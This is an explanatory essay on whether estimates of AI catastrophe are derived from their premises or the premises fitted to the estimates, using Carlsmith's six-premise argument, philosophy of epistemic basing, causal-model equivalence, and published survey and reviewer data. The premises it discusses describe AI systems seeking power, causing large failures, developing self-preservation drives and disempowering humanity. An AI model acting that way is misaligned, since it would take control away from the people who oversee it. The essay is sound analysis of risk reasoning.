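# Reasoning backward from AI catastrophe estimates to their premises

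## The question and the background it needs

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021), who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated a roughly 5% chance that AI systems seeking power over people will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He listed six premises, gave each one a probability, and multiplied the six. The paper derives the estimate from the premises, but it is harder to know whether his thinking went in that order. Someone who already believed "about 5%" could have picked six numbers that multiply to it, and the published argument would look the same.

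Many people now give a *catastrophe estimate*, their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The popular name for it is p(doom). The estimates span almost the whole range of probabilities. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has given 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, 10% to 25%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The estimates differ partly because some of these people mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Experts also fall back on best guesses because so little empirical evidence exists, as Lohn points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told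 CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

If that is right, most catastrophe estimates are *direct estimates*, meaning single numbers that weren't calculated by multiplying others together. But the people who give them can usually also give reasons, often detailed ones, and they argue about those reasons as though the number depended on them.

### Six premises and a product

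A *premise* is a claim offered in support of a catastrophe estimate, usually with its own probability. Carlsmith's premises concern APS systems, his term for AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer real power (scientific research, strategy, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over humans would bring them. The last column below gives the running product of the probabilities.

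| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
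| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication relies on the chain rule of probability:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

"B given A" means the probability of B in the cases where A is true. With six claims, each claim's probability assumes that all the earlier ones hold, and multiplying the six probabilities gives the *premise product*. For premise 4, a 65% chance of a trillion-dollar AI accident applies only to a world in which firms badly want these systems and safe ones are much harder to build than tempting but unsafe ones. Carlsmith says that assuming premises 2 and 3 raises his probability for premise 4 a lot. A reader who forgets the earlier assumptions will tend to use lower probabilities,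 which makes the product too small.

Carlsmith acknowledges this hazard and another that biases the product in the same direction. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise tends to make the product too low. He also notes that catastrophe could occur even if some of his premises are false, so the product is a lower bound, and he would add a percentage point or two for the routes it misses. Low-end and high-end values for the premises gave products of about 0.1% and 40%, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

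The chain rule relates seven numbers, the probabilities of six premises and their product, and any six of them fix the seventh. If someone is convinced that the total is 1% and accepts Carlsmith's figures for every premise but the third, the third has to be about 8%. Someone convinced of 50% needs six premises at roughly 89% each. A person can therefore work from premises to conclusion or from conclusion to premises, and the numbers will be consistent either way.

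### Forward, backward, or neither

*Forward inference* is forming or changing the estimate because of the premises. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher somewhat more hopeful than Carlsmith about remedies, gave an example in the Alignment Newsletter. He assigned his own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises without looking at Carlsmith's figures and got 3%, then decided he had set premise 4 too low and moved to about 4%. A more pessimistic engineer might start from Carlsmith's figures and watch several attempts at alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) fail. She might then double premise 3 to 80%, which doubles the product to about 10%, and accept the new total.

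*Backward inference* is forming or changing the premises because of the estimate. An optimist feels sure that the risk is about 1%, multiplies her first guesses, gets 5%, and concludes that she must have overrated the difficulty of alignment. A pessimist who holds 50% gets the same 5% from the same exercise and decides that his guesses were timid, so he raises them until they agree with him. (Brain-imaging researchers use "reverse inference" for something unrelated, namely inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region.)

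On the *disposition account*, a general trait or outlook produces both the estimate and the premises, and no inference connects them. Someone who expects institutions to cope gives a low probability to both catastrophe and premise 5, and would have given either answer without hearing the other question. Someone who expects powerful technologies to escape their makers' control gives two high numbers in the same way. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey article on reasons for belief, describes Jessie, who has a brain lesion that gives her groundless beliefs. The lesion is a reason why she believes these things, but it is not *her* reason for believing them. On the disposition account, temperament similarly explains why people hold their estimates and premises without being their reason for holding them.

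More than one account can fit the same person. Carlsmith reports that his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations are salient to him. The effect of mood looks like disposition (a mood is not quite a trait, but it affects the estimate at the same point), while the effect of salient considerations could be honest forward reasoning. He also gives two reasons to doubt his argument as a whole: detailed visions of the future generally turn out wrong, and the people he talks to about AI risk are heavily selected for worrying about it. He says he tried, hazily, to incorporate such doubts into the probabilities he reported, but he does not say how large the adjustment was. To the extent that a doubt about the whole argument lowered his probability for a single premise, he was openly reasoning backward within the best-known forward argument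 in the field.

Nothing in this case suggests that Carlsmith wanted 5% to be the answer. *Motivated reasoning* is reasoning biased by what a person wants to be true or wants to be seen to believe, and it is separate from the direction of reasoning. Suppose someone dreads an AI catastrophe but trusts a panel of forecasters who put its probability at 20%, so she infers that alignment must be harder than she had thought. She has reasoned backward to a conclusion she doesn't want, and she may well be right to do so if the panel knows something that her premises leave out. Motive can also bias forward reasoning. An employee of an AI company who needs to believe that his work is harmless might talk himself into a low figure for premise 3 and then multiply the probabilities honestly.

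*Rationalization*, in the broad sense, is giving reasons for a conclusion that one did not reach through those reasons. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) uses a stricter definition, in which a factor with little bearing on the truth, such as self-interest, makes a person favour a conclusion and then biases how they search for and assess justifications for it. The man who picks 50% because his friends would think less of him for 5%, and then looks for arguments, meets this definition, but the woman who trusts the forecasters does not.

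### Having a reason and believing for that reason

In an example from Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, two students have done exceptionally well in their papers and exams, and both believe that they will get an A. Anna believes it because of her marks, while Barry believes it because he hopes it is true. Barry has just as good a reason as Anna but does not believe for that reason. Philosophers call the link that Barry's belief lacks the *basing relation*. Keith Allen Korcz's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that it holds between a reason and a belief when the reason is one for which the person holds the belief. Anyone who can recite Carlsmith's six premises and agree with them has six reasons, but that person's catastrophe estimate may not rest on them.

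Causal accounts hold that a belief rests on a reason when the reason causes the belief in the right way. For the philosopher Paul Moser, the reason has to sustain the belief, which is different from starting it. Most people who know that tigers are native to Asia have long forgotten how they learned it. Conversely, Ye's theory seems to allow a person to acquire a belief first and rest it on a reason later. Asking whether a catastrophe estimate or its premises came first therefore mixes two questions, where the number came from and what sustains it now. A person may have picked up 20% from friends at university and, ten years on, hold it entirely because of premises worked out since. For anyone trying to change that person's mind by arguing about premises, what sustains the estimate now matters more than where it came from.

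It is hard to say what "in the right way" means. Alvin Plantinga imagines suddenly seeing Sylvia, getting rattled, and spilling hot tea on his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't a reason for that belief. Something similar could easily happen with AI risk if a vivid account of premise 5 frightens a reader and the fright, rather than an inference, raises the estimate. Kevin McCain's version of the causal account handles the tea case by counting only direct causes. Roughly, a reason counts if changing it would change the belief while the other causes stay fixed, and if the person's reasons together are enough to sustain the belief on their own. This version is the most useful to an experimenter because it describes an intervention, in which the experimenter changes the premise, holds everything else fixed, and sees whether the estimate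 moves.

*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes a similar, dispositional account, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief when they lose the reason. People who argue about AI risk use a related informal idea, the *crux*, which is a premise that a person says would change their conclusion if it changed. People can be wrong about what their beliefs rest on, so their conclusion may not depend on the crux they name.

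Counterfactual accounts, which loosen the causal requirement, began as a response to a case devised by Keith Lehrer. A lawyer's client is accused of eight murders. The evidence for the first seven is overwhelming, and everyone assumes he also committed the eighth. The lawyer trusts fortune-telling cards, and he believes his client is innocent of the eighth because the cards indicate it. He then finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. Only the cards could overcome his wish to see all the murders solved; the argument could never have done so on its own. Lehrer held that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Marshall Swain built a theory to support this verdict, on which a belief also rests on a reason that *would have* caused it had the actual cause been absent. Alvin Goldman was unconvinced, on the grounds that a man who fixes his belief solely by the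 cards does not have knowledge.

Many people in debates about AI are in the lawyer's position. Suppose someone has a gut feeling that the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and later writes down six premises that yield the same figure. She would have reached 5% from the premises even without the gut feeling. Her estimate is based on the premises according to Swain's theory, but not according to a strict causal theory.

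Joseph Tolliver's objection to Swain is even more relevant to catastrophe estimates. A physics student measures the length of a pendulum and calculates its period, the time it takes to complete a swing. Her belief about the period rests on her belief about the length. But the formula also works in the other direction, so if she had lacked the measurement and kept both beliefs, her belief about the period would have supported her belief about the length. Swain's theory therefore seems to count the period as a basis for the length, which is the wrong way round. (A defender could reply that this requires a fresh inference, which the theory ought to exclude.) The chain rule is reversible in the same way, since any number in it can be calculated from the others. To learn what an estimate is based on, one has to find out which numbers the person started with and which they calculated.

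### "The bottom line"

The usual phrase for backward reasoning, "writing the bottom line first", comes from *The Bottom Line*, an essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007). Yudkowsky imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Imperfect signs, such as a blue stamp or a shiny surface, point to one box or the other. A "clever arguer" sells his services to the highest bidder, who happens to own box B. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B and leaves out the rest.

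Yudkowsky argues that the chance of the arguer's conclusion being true is fixed once he writes it down. The diamond is in box A in some fixed share of the possible worlds where he writes "box B" on the bottom line. Reasons he adds higher up the page change neither the ink nor the boxes, so they cannot make the conclusion more likely to be true. His bottom line is evidence of who paid more. A "curious inquirer", by contrast, first lists all the signs on both boxes and then works out an 85% probability for box B. Different signs would have led her to a different number, so her number is informative. Two days later Yudkowsky called her procedure "forward flow" and the arguer's "backward flow", and kept the word "rationality" for forward flow.

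The argument is sound if a conclusion can't change once it is written down. People can usually revise theirs, and one reader illustrated the difference with numbers. Someone starts at 65 when an unbiased look at the evidence would give 45. The starting figure biases their argument, but working through it still brings their answer down to 55. Repeating this over some years may nearly eliminate the original bias. *Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to Yudkowsky, says that its writer always has a conclusion before he argues: he reaches it by intuition, looks for a chain of reasoning that supports it, then checks the chain and discards whatever is defective. In his experience, the bias does its damage at the checking stage, where he stops too early when he likes the answer. On that description, never being willing to revise a conclusion is a bigger problem than starting from one.

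A list of premises that someone composed to fit a number may still contain true and important premises, just as the clever arguer's blue stamp is real and boxes with diamonds do carry blue stamps more often. But the reader cannot treat the premises' agreement with the number as support for it. Yudkowsky meant the essay as a caution for one's own thinking and warned against using it on opponents. He observed that the world's cleverest arguer may point out that the sun is shining, and it will still probably be daytime. The caution applies equally to someone whose estimate is 1% and someone whose estimate is 90%.

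The first reader to comment on *The Bottom Line* asked what would count as evidence that an author had written the conclusion first, and remarked that newspapers and academic journals provide little of it. Another reader suggested a record of accuracy, the absence of an incentive for bias, and spot checks for one-sided selection of evidence. Those are sensible grounds for trusting an author, but they do not show whether the author started from the conclusion, because a careful and disinterested person can do that too.

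## What each account predicts, and why correlations cannot decide

One way to look for the direction of reasoning is to survey a few hundred people. A researcher asks each of them for a catastrophe estimate and for their probabilities on two premises, say that alignment will be difficult and that institutions will react too slowly. She standardizes the answers, which means that she replaces each one with the number of standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) by which it lies above or below the average. Then she calculates the correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two answers rise in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Suppose she gets these:

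| | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Premise 2 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Estimate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |

People who expect alignment to be difficult also tend to expect institutions to be slow, and people who expect either tend to give high catastrophe estimates. Forward inference, backward inference and the disposition account can each produce these correlations, at the same sizes, so the correlations don't show that the premises drive the estimates.

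### Three ways to get the same table

Under forward inference, people arrive with premises that already correlate at 0.49, perhaps because they have read the same books, and they work out the estimate from them:

estimate = 0.47 × premise 1 + 0.47 × premise 2 + noise

"Noise" is everything else that affects the answer. Real premises multiply, but logarithms turn a product into a sum, so adding them is a reasonable simplification. The correlation between premise 1 and the estimate has two parts. Premise 1 contributes 0.47 directly. People who are one unit higher on premise 1 are also, on average, 0.49 higher on premise 2, which adds 0.47 × 0.49 = 0.23, for a total of 0.70.

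Under backward inference, people start with the estimate and adjust each premise to it:

premise 1 = 0.70 × estimate + noise

premise 2 = 0.70 × estimate + separate noise

Each premise correlates 0.70 with the estimate by construction. The premises correlate with each other only because each depends on the estimate, so the correlation between any two is 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49.

On the disposition account, a trait the researcher hasn't measured, such as general gloom about technology, influences people's answers on both the premises and the estimate. Its *loading* (its weight on an answer) is 0.70 for each premise and 1.0 for the estimate. The premises again correlate 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 with each other, and each correlates 0.70 × 1.0 = 0.70 with the estimate.

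If all the noise is normally distributed, the three models predict the same value for every statistic the researcher could compute, so a bigger sample would not help her. Looking only at people who share the same estimate would not help either, because the premises are uncorrelated among them under all three models (0.49 − 0.70 × 0.70 = 0). Under backward inference and the disposition account, this correlation must be zero because the estimate captures everything the premises have in common. Under forward inference, it is zero by coincidence. The premises start out positively correlated, but among people with the same total, those who are high on one premise are usually lower on the other, and here the two effects cancel.

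A statistician could fairly count that coincidence as evidence against forward inference, which is equally compatible with a correlation of 0.40 or 0.60 between the premises, but she would need a lot of data. With 111 respondents, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.49 runs from about 0.33 to 0.62.

Correlations would be more informative if the premises hardly correlated with each other. Suppose the correlation between premises were 0.10 instead of 0.49, while each premise still correlated 0.70 with the estimate. Forward inference could produce this pattern with weights of 0.64. A single disposition could not, because its loading on the estimate would have to be about 2.2, and the loading of one trait on a standardized answer can't exceed 1. Under forward inference, the estimate would be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* calls a *collider*, a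 variable on which two causal arrows converge and whose causes can be independent of each other.

Simple backward inference also fails, since it implies a correlation of 0.49. But someone who fixes the total first and then solves for a premise must lower the figure for one premise if they raise the figure for another. This compensation reduces the correlation between premises, and enough of it gives 0.10. A low correlation would therefore count against the disposition account and simple backward inference, but not against backward reasoning that adjusts the premises to fit the total.

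The same problem arises in the study of depression. Insomnia and feelings of worthlessness tend to occur together, and the traditional explanation is that an unobserved condition, depression, causes both. The rival explanation is that symptoms cause one another. For example, bad sleep lowers a person's energy, and low energy reduces their self-esteem. *Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016) shows that for yes-or-no symptoms, a class of models built on hidden traits and a class built on interacting symptoms give exactly the same probability for every pattern of symptoms.

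MacCallum et al. studied 53 published applications of models for tables of correlations and related statistics. They found that equivalent models existed routinely, often in large numbers, but that empirical studies almost never considered them. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) gives a graphical criterion for when two causal models are equivalent, including models with unobserved variables, such as a disposition.

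### When the estimate is almost the disposition

If the loading is 1.0, the estimate measures the disposition perfectly, and the two are the same number once the researcher has standardized both. Replacing "disposition" with "estimate" in the equation for premise 1 then gives the backward equation. At that point, saying that someone's gloom makes her think alignment is hard is almost the same as saying that her belief that we are doomed makes her think so.

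The accounts make different predictions only when the stated estimate changes and the disposition does not. Suppose a gloomy woman learns that a panel of forecasters puts the risk at 2%. She trusts them and lowers her estimate, but she remains just as gloomy. If her old estimate was causing her premises, she will now decide that alignment is easier than she had thought, but if her gloom was causing them, they will not change.

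A perfect measure is unrealistic, because estimates can drift with mood, as Carlsmith's does, and a survey records a single day's answer. If the loading is 0.90 for the estimate and 0.78 for each premise, the premises still correlate 0.70 with the estimate (0.78 × 0.90), but they now correlate 0.61 with each other, more than the 0.49 that backward inference implies. Some correlation between the premises also remains among people who share an estimate because, as Epskamp and colleagues point out, conditioning on other observed variables does not completely remove the association between two variables with a hidden common cause.

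A defender of backward inference can reasonably reply that this test does not separate the two accounts, because the number in the survey is only a noisy report of the estimate a person really holds. If the held estimate causes each premise with weight 0.78, and correlates 0.90 with the number the person writes down, the table again shows 0.70 and 0.61. The hidden variable is then a settled conviction about AI instead of a general outlook. This makes the dispute partly about words, but it still matters how broad the hidden variable is. General gloom should also affect someone's views on nuclear war and pandemics, which a conviction about AI need not do.

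### Changing one thing and watching the rest

Experiments can separate accounts that correlations cannot, because setting a variable is different from observing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob controls the gas, the gas and the igniter control the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. Someone who sees a high flame can infer that the knob is turned up. But if someone sets the flame directly, overriding its usual controls, the meat cooks differently and the knob stays where it was.

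A *conclusion manipulation* sets the flame, so to speak. It changes someone's catastrophe estimate and gives them no information about the premises. A *premise manipulation* changes one premise and gives no other information about the conclusion. If a change of one unit is one standard deviation, the three models predict the following:

| Account | Raise the estimate by 1: each premise moves by | Raise one premise by 1: the estimate moves by |
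|---|---|---|
| Forward inference | 0 | 0.47 |
| Backward inference | 0.70 | 0 |
| Disposition | 0 | 0 |

All three models imply that people who are one unit higher on a premise have estimates 0.70 higher on average. Raising a premise by experiment moves the estimate by 0.47 at most in this table, because the experimenter has left the other premise alone, whereas in the survey the two tend to rise together. (This assumes that people don't infer one premise from the other. If the whole correlation of 0.49 came from people inferring premise 2 from premise 1, raising premise 1 would lift the estimate by the full 0.70.)

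The disposition account is the hardest to confirm because it predicts two null results, which a badly run experiment can also produce. Participants who ignore the forecasters' panel, for example, will not change their premises, so the experimenter has to check at least that their estimates moved. She also has to avoid changing the disposition by accident. A frightening film might raise people's estimates by making them gloomier in general. Under the disposition account, their premises would then rise too, and she would mistake the result for backward inference.

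Research in psychology supports both the method and the warning. Epskamp and colleagues note that reducing a patient's insomnia should also change the patient's feelings of worthlessness if symptoms cause one another, but not if a hidden condition causes both.

Romeijn and Williamson (2018), in *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling*, consider a correlation between fear and loathing that might come from a direct link or from an underlying depression. Even if we assume depression is the cause, a survey with yes-or-no answers cannot determine the model's five unknown quantities, because the data supply only three independent frequencies. Infinitely many solutions fit equally well. Data from interventions can rule out some of them, but only if the researcher already knows how the system behaves under the intervention. For catastrophe estimates, that means knowing what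 else the panel's figure changed in the participant's mind.

### Influence in both directions

Each of the pure accounts sets at least one influence to exactly zero, and we have little reason to expect that of a real person. Suppose the estimate responds to each premise with weight 0.30, and each premise responds to the estimate with weight 0.44. If the noise in the premises is also slightly correlated, this mixed model gives the original table of correlations too, within rounding. So do weights of 0.20 and 0.56, and a continuous range of other pairs between pure forward and pure backward inference. A researcher with only the table cannot tell where in that range her respondents lie.

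The mixed model's predictions for the experiments differ from all the others'. If the experimenter raises the estimate by one unit and holds it there, each premise rises by 0.44. If she raises premise 1 by one unit and holds it there, the estimate at first rises by 0.30. That raises premise 2 by about 0.13, which raises the estimate a bit further, and so on, until the estimate has risen by about 0.35 and premise 2 by about 0.15. None of the three pure models predicts this rise in premise 2, in which participants come to expect slow institutions because their estimate rose, although the experimenter told them nothing about slow institutions.

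The mixed case is probably the most common. Carlsmith multiplied his premises forward, but his allowance for doubts about the whole argument may have led him to adjust them. Anyone who notices that their six premises don't multiply out to their total can sensibly change whichever number they trust least, which will sometimes be a premise and sometimes the total. Someone who argues about AI for ten years will have many occasions to do both, and their disposition can also influence all the numbers during that time.

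The two directions may not be equally strong. Influence could run almost entirely one way in a forecaster who has never thought about the subject, and almost entirely the other way in an activist. It is therefore useful to estimate how strong each direction is for different kinds of people.

Strong influence in both directions would also make beliefs prone to sudden, large changes. Epskamp and colleagues describe how a weakly connected network of symptoms needs a severe shock, such as the death of a spouse, to tip into depression, while in a strongly connected one an annoying phone call might be enough. Applying this to AI risk is speculative, but it would explain how one vivid essay could raise a reader's estimate from 2% to 50%. Afterwards the reader would sincerely hold every premise and could cite each as a reason.

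### A real survey with the same ambiguity

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the closest real counterpart to the invented survey. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Of these, 111 (about 10%) replied, and 87 reached the final third of the questionnaire. Academics made up 66.3%, people in industry 16.3% and AI safety researchers 9.3%. Those percentages fit 57, 14 and 8 people out of 86, so there were about eight safety researchers. Most of these safety researchers came through the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the work.

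Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, and rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field distilled the statements from objections that experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews. None of the nine measures a respondent's probability of catastrophe. The closest is "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", and several others could serve as premises.

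The answers fell into two clusters. In one, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", people tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, that future AIs will have no goals of their own, and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. In the other, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people tended to agree that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. Field drew a link between two beliefs only where the correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant.

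Respondents who were less familiar with safety concepts also tended to be less concerned. Only 21% knew *instrumental convergence* well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Familiarity with it correlated −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, a real but weak relationship that accounts for about 5% of the variation. Of those who knew the concept, 29% thought that future AIs will be mere tools, against 41% of the rest. Another concept was *scalable oversight*, which covers methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with that term, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, against 41% of the others.

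Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with its premises. On this forward account, people who learn the arguments accept the premises and then become concerned, and the sceptics have yet to meet the arguments. A backward account fits equally well. People who already fear AI read about it, learn the vocabulary, and stop believing that a dangerous AI could simply be switched off. People who think the fear is silly have no reason to read about scalable oversight, and they go on thinking that an off switch would be enough.

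The disposition account also fits. Some people enjoy reasoning about hypothetical future systems, while others trust only what they can test on present ones. Enjoying that kind of reasoning could lead someone both to read the safety literature and to be concerned. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with empirical machine learning, as one would expect from a difference in either taste or careers.

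Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, where 1 is strong disagreement, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. On whether drives for self-preservation will emerge, the three groups barely differed (3.71, 3.35 and 3.36). So they disagree sharply about the conclusion and hardly at all about a premise that many arguments for AI risk rely on. This does not favour any of the accounts, because each can fit the result by changing one number. A forward reasoner may give the premise little weight, a backward reasoner may not have adjusted it, and a disposition may have a small loading on it.

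The clusters might even come from who answered the email. *Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) shows that a common cause, mutual influence, and selection can all produce mathematically identical patterns in yes-or-no data. In its selection model, the variables are unrelated in the population, but a case is most likely to enter the data when its variables all point the same way. This could easily happen in a survey about AI risk. People alarmed by every concern might reply because the subject seems urgent, people who find every concern absurd might reply to say so, and people with mixed views might delete the email. Field mentions a different bias, that experts already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. Nine in ten people did not reply, so either bias is possible.

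Field also included a randomized experiment in which each respondent read one of four passages and then rated the statements again. Three were warnings: one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about alignment, one by the technologist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general, and one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describing a dramatic near-future scenario. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI. Concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to establish that the readings had any effect.

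Field takes the small shifts as a sign of robust worldviews, and suggests that people may be defensive. The small shifts are some evidence against the idea that sceptics just haven't encountered the arguments, since a passage by Russell introduces them to some. But 87 people were spread over four passages, or about 22 for each, so the study could have missed a moderate effect, and reading a short excerpt is much less than knowing a literature. The passages also argued for premises and conclusion together, so even a large shift in both would not have shown which caused the other.

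## Checking published premises against published totals

When people publish both their premises and their total, anyone can multiply the premise probabilities and compare the product with the total. This is possible for a dozen people besides Carlsmith. Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to comment on a draft of his report, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) has a table of their probabilities for his six premises next to their overall estimates. Most of the numbers date from 2021. Carlsmith added the forecaster Eli Lifland's in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023, so the table is not a guide to what these people think today.

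### Eleven rows to multiply

The numbered columns follow Carlsmith's order: timelines, incentives, alignment difficulty, high-impact failures, disempowerment, catastrophe.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% | 12% |
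| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 1.7% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

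Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, regrouped the premises into three and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. His stated total is "more than 77%". The twelfth reviewer, an anonymous computer scientist, skipped one premise and gave several answers only as bounds, so that row has no product.

Ten of the eleven products match the stated totals, allowing for rounding. As with Carlsmith's own figures, the match doesn't show whether the premises or the total came first. A reviewer may have changed a premise and multiplied again several times, and the published row gives only the final figures.

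Small clues in the numbers don't help much either in showing whether someone chose the premises to fit the total. Nobody has a gut feeling of one in five million, so the philosopher David Thorstad almost certainly got his total by multiplying. But he could still have begun with the conviction that the risk is negligible and let it guide his choice of 0.1% and 0.5%. Neel Nanda would have gained nothing by tuning his oddly exact 63% and 64% to reach a neat 9%, because 65% for both would have given 9.4%, which also rounds to 9%. Lifland wrote out the six-way multiplication when he gave his total, which shows how he did the last step but not where the six numbers came from.

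Some of the reviewers' premise values probably came from Carlsmith. The reviewers had read a draft that included his probabilities, and four of them gave the same 80% for incentives. Leopold Aschenbrenner's figures match Carlsmith's for premises 2, 3 and 4, and his changes to the other three make his total a tenth of Carlsmith's. If a reviewer keeps a value because it is in the draft and seems reasonable, the reviewer's total has not influenced it.

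The exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster. The probabilities he gives his premises multiply to about 44%, but his stated total is 65%. The two would match if he had calculated the total from the premises or fitted the premises to the total, so he must have arrived at them at least partly separately.

The premises and the total can be consistent despite the gap, because the column heading asks for an overall p(doom) by 2070, which may include catastrophes that don't satisfy all six premises. Carlsmith allowed one or two percentage points for these, but Kokotajlo would have to allow 21, which implies a 38% chance of catastrophe if at least one premise fails. That is high but not absurd for someone as worried as he is. The table also lists two of his objections that would justify a higher total. He distrusts long chains of premises, and he gives some weight to the opinions of people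 more pessimistic than he is.

### Nine people's premises

Nine reviewers gave all six probabilities, which is far too few to learn much from correlations. A *rank correlation* suits these data because it uses only the order of the answers, so Thorstad's tiny numbers don't dominate the result. Alignment difficulty has a rank correlation of 0.95 with disempowerment, 0.59 with timelines and 0.26 with incentives.

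With nine people, the rough 95% confidence interval is −0.13 to 0.90 for the correlation of 0.59, and −0.49 to 0.79 for the correlation of 0.26. Without Thorstad, the 0.26 becomes −0.07. Only the 0.95 looks solid, since it stays at 0.93 without Thorstad. But it is the largest of fifteen pairwise correlations, and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

If the 0.95 is roughly right, reviewers who found alignment hard also tended to expect a failure to end in disempowerment. General pessimism about AI would produce this pattern, and so would a specific belief, such as that capabilities will jump suddenly, making systems harder both to align and to stop. General pessimism should also raise estimates for the other premises, but the table contains some evidence against this. Anonymous 1 gave 80% for alignment difficulty and 90% for disempowerment, but only 10% for high-impact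 failures, because this reviewer expected warning signs and corrections to prevent them.

### When medians don't multiply

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, gave almost the same survey to 21 *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. Carlsmith published the results in October 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

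| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 1% |

The stated total is about five times the product. This could mean that the superforecasters estimated 1% directly and didn't revise it when their premises implied less. But it could also happen if each of them multiplied correctly, because the product of the medians generally isn't the median of the products. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 10% and 90%, a second gives them 90% and 10%, and a third gives both 10%. Their totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median total is 9%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is only 1%.

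The reviewers show the same effect in the other direction. Among the nine with complete rows, the medians for the six premises multiply to 9.6%, while the median stated total is 3.5%. Yet eight of the nine gave totals that match their own premises. A gap between the product of a group's median premises and its median total is therefore no evidence that anyone in the group was inconsistent. Finding an inconsistency requires individual rows. The group's make-up also matters. The superforecasters first answered alone, then debated on a shared platform where, as Carlsmith understood it, others added their judgments.

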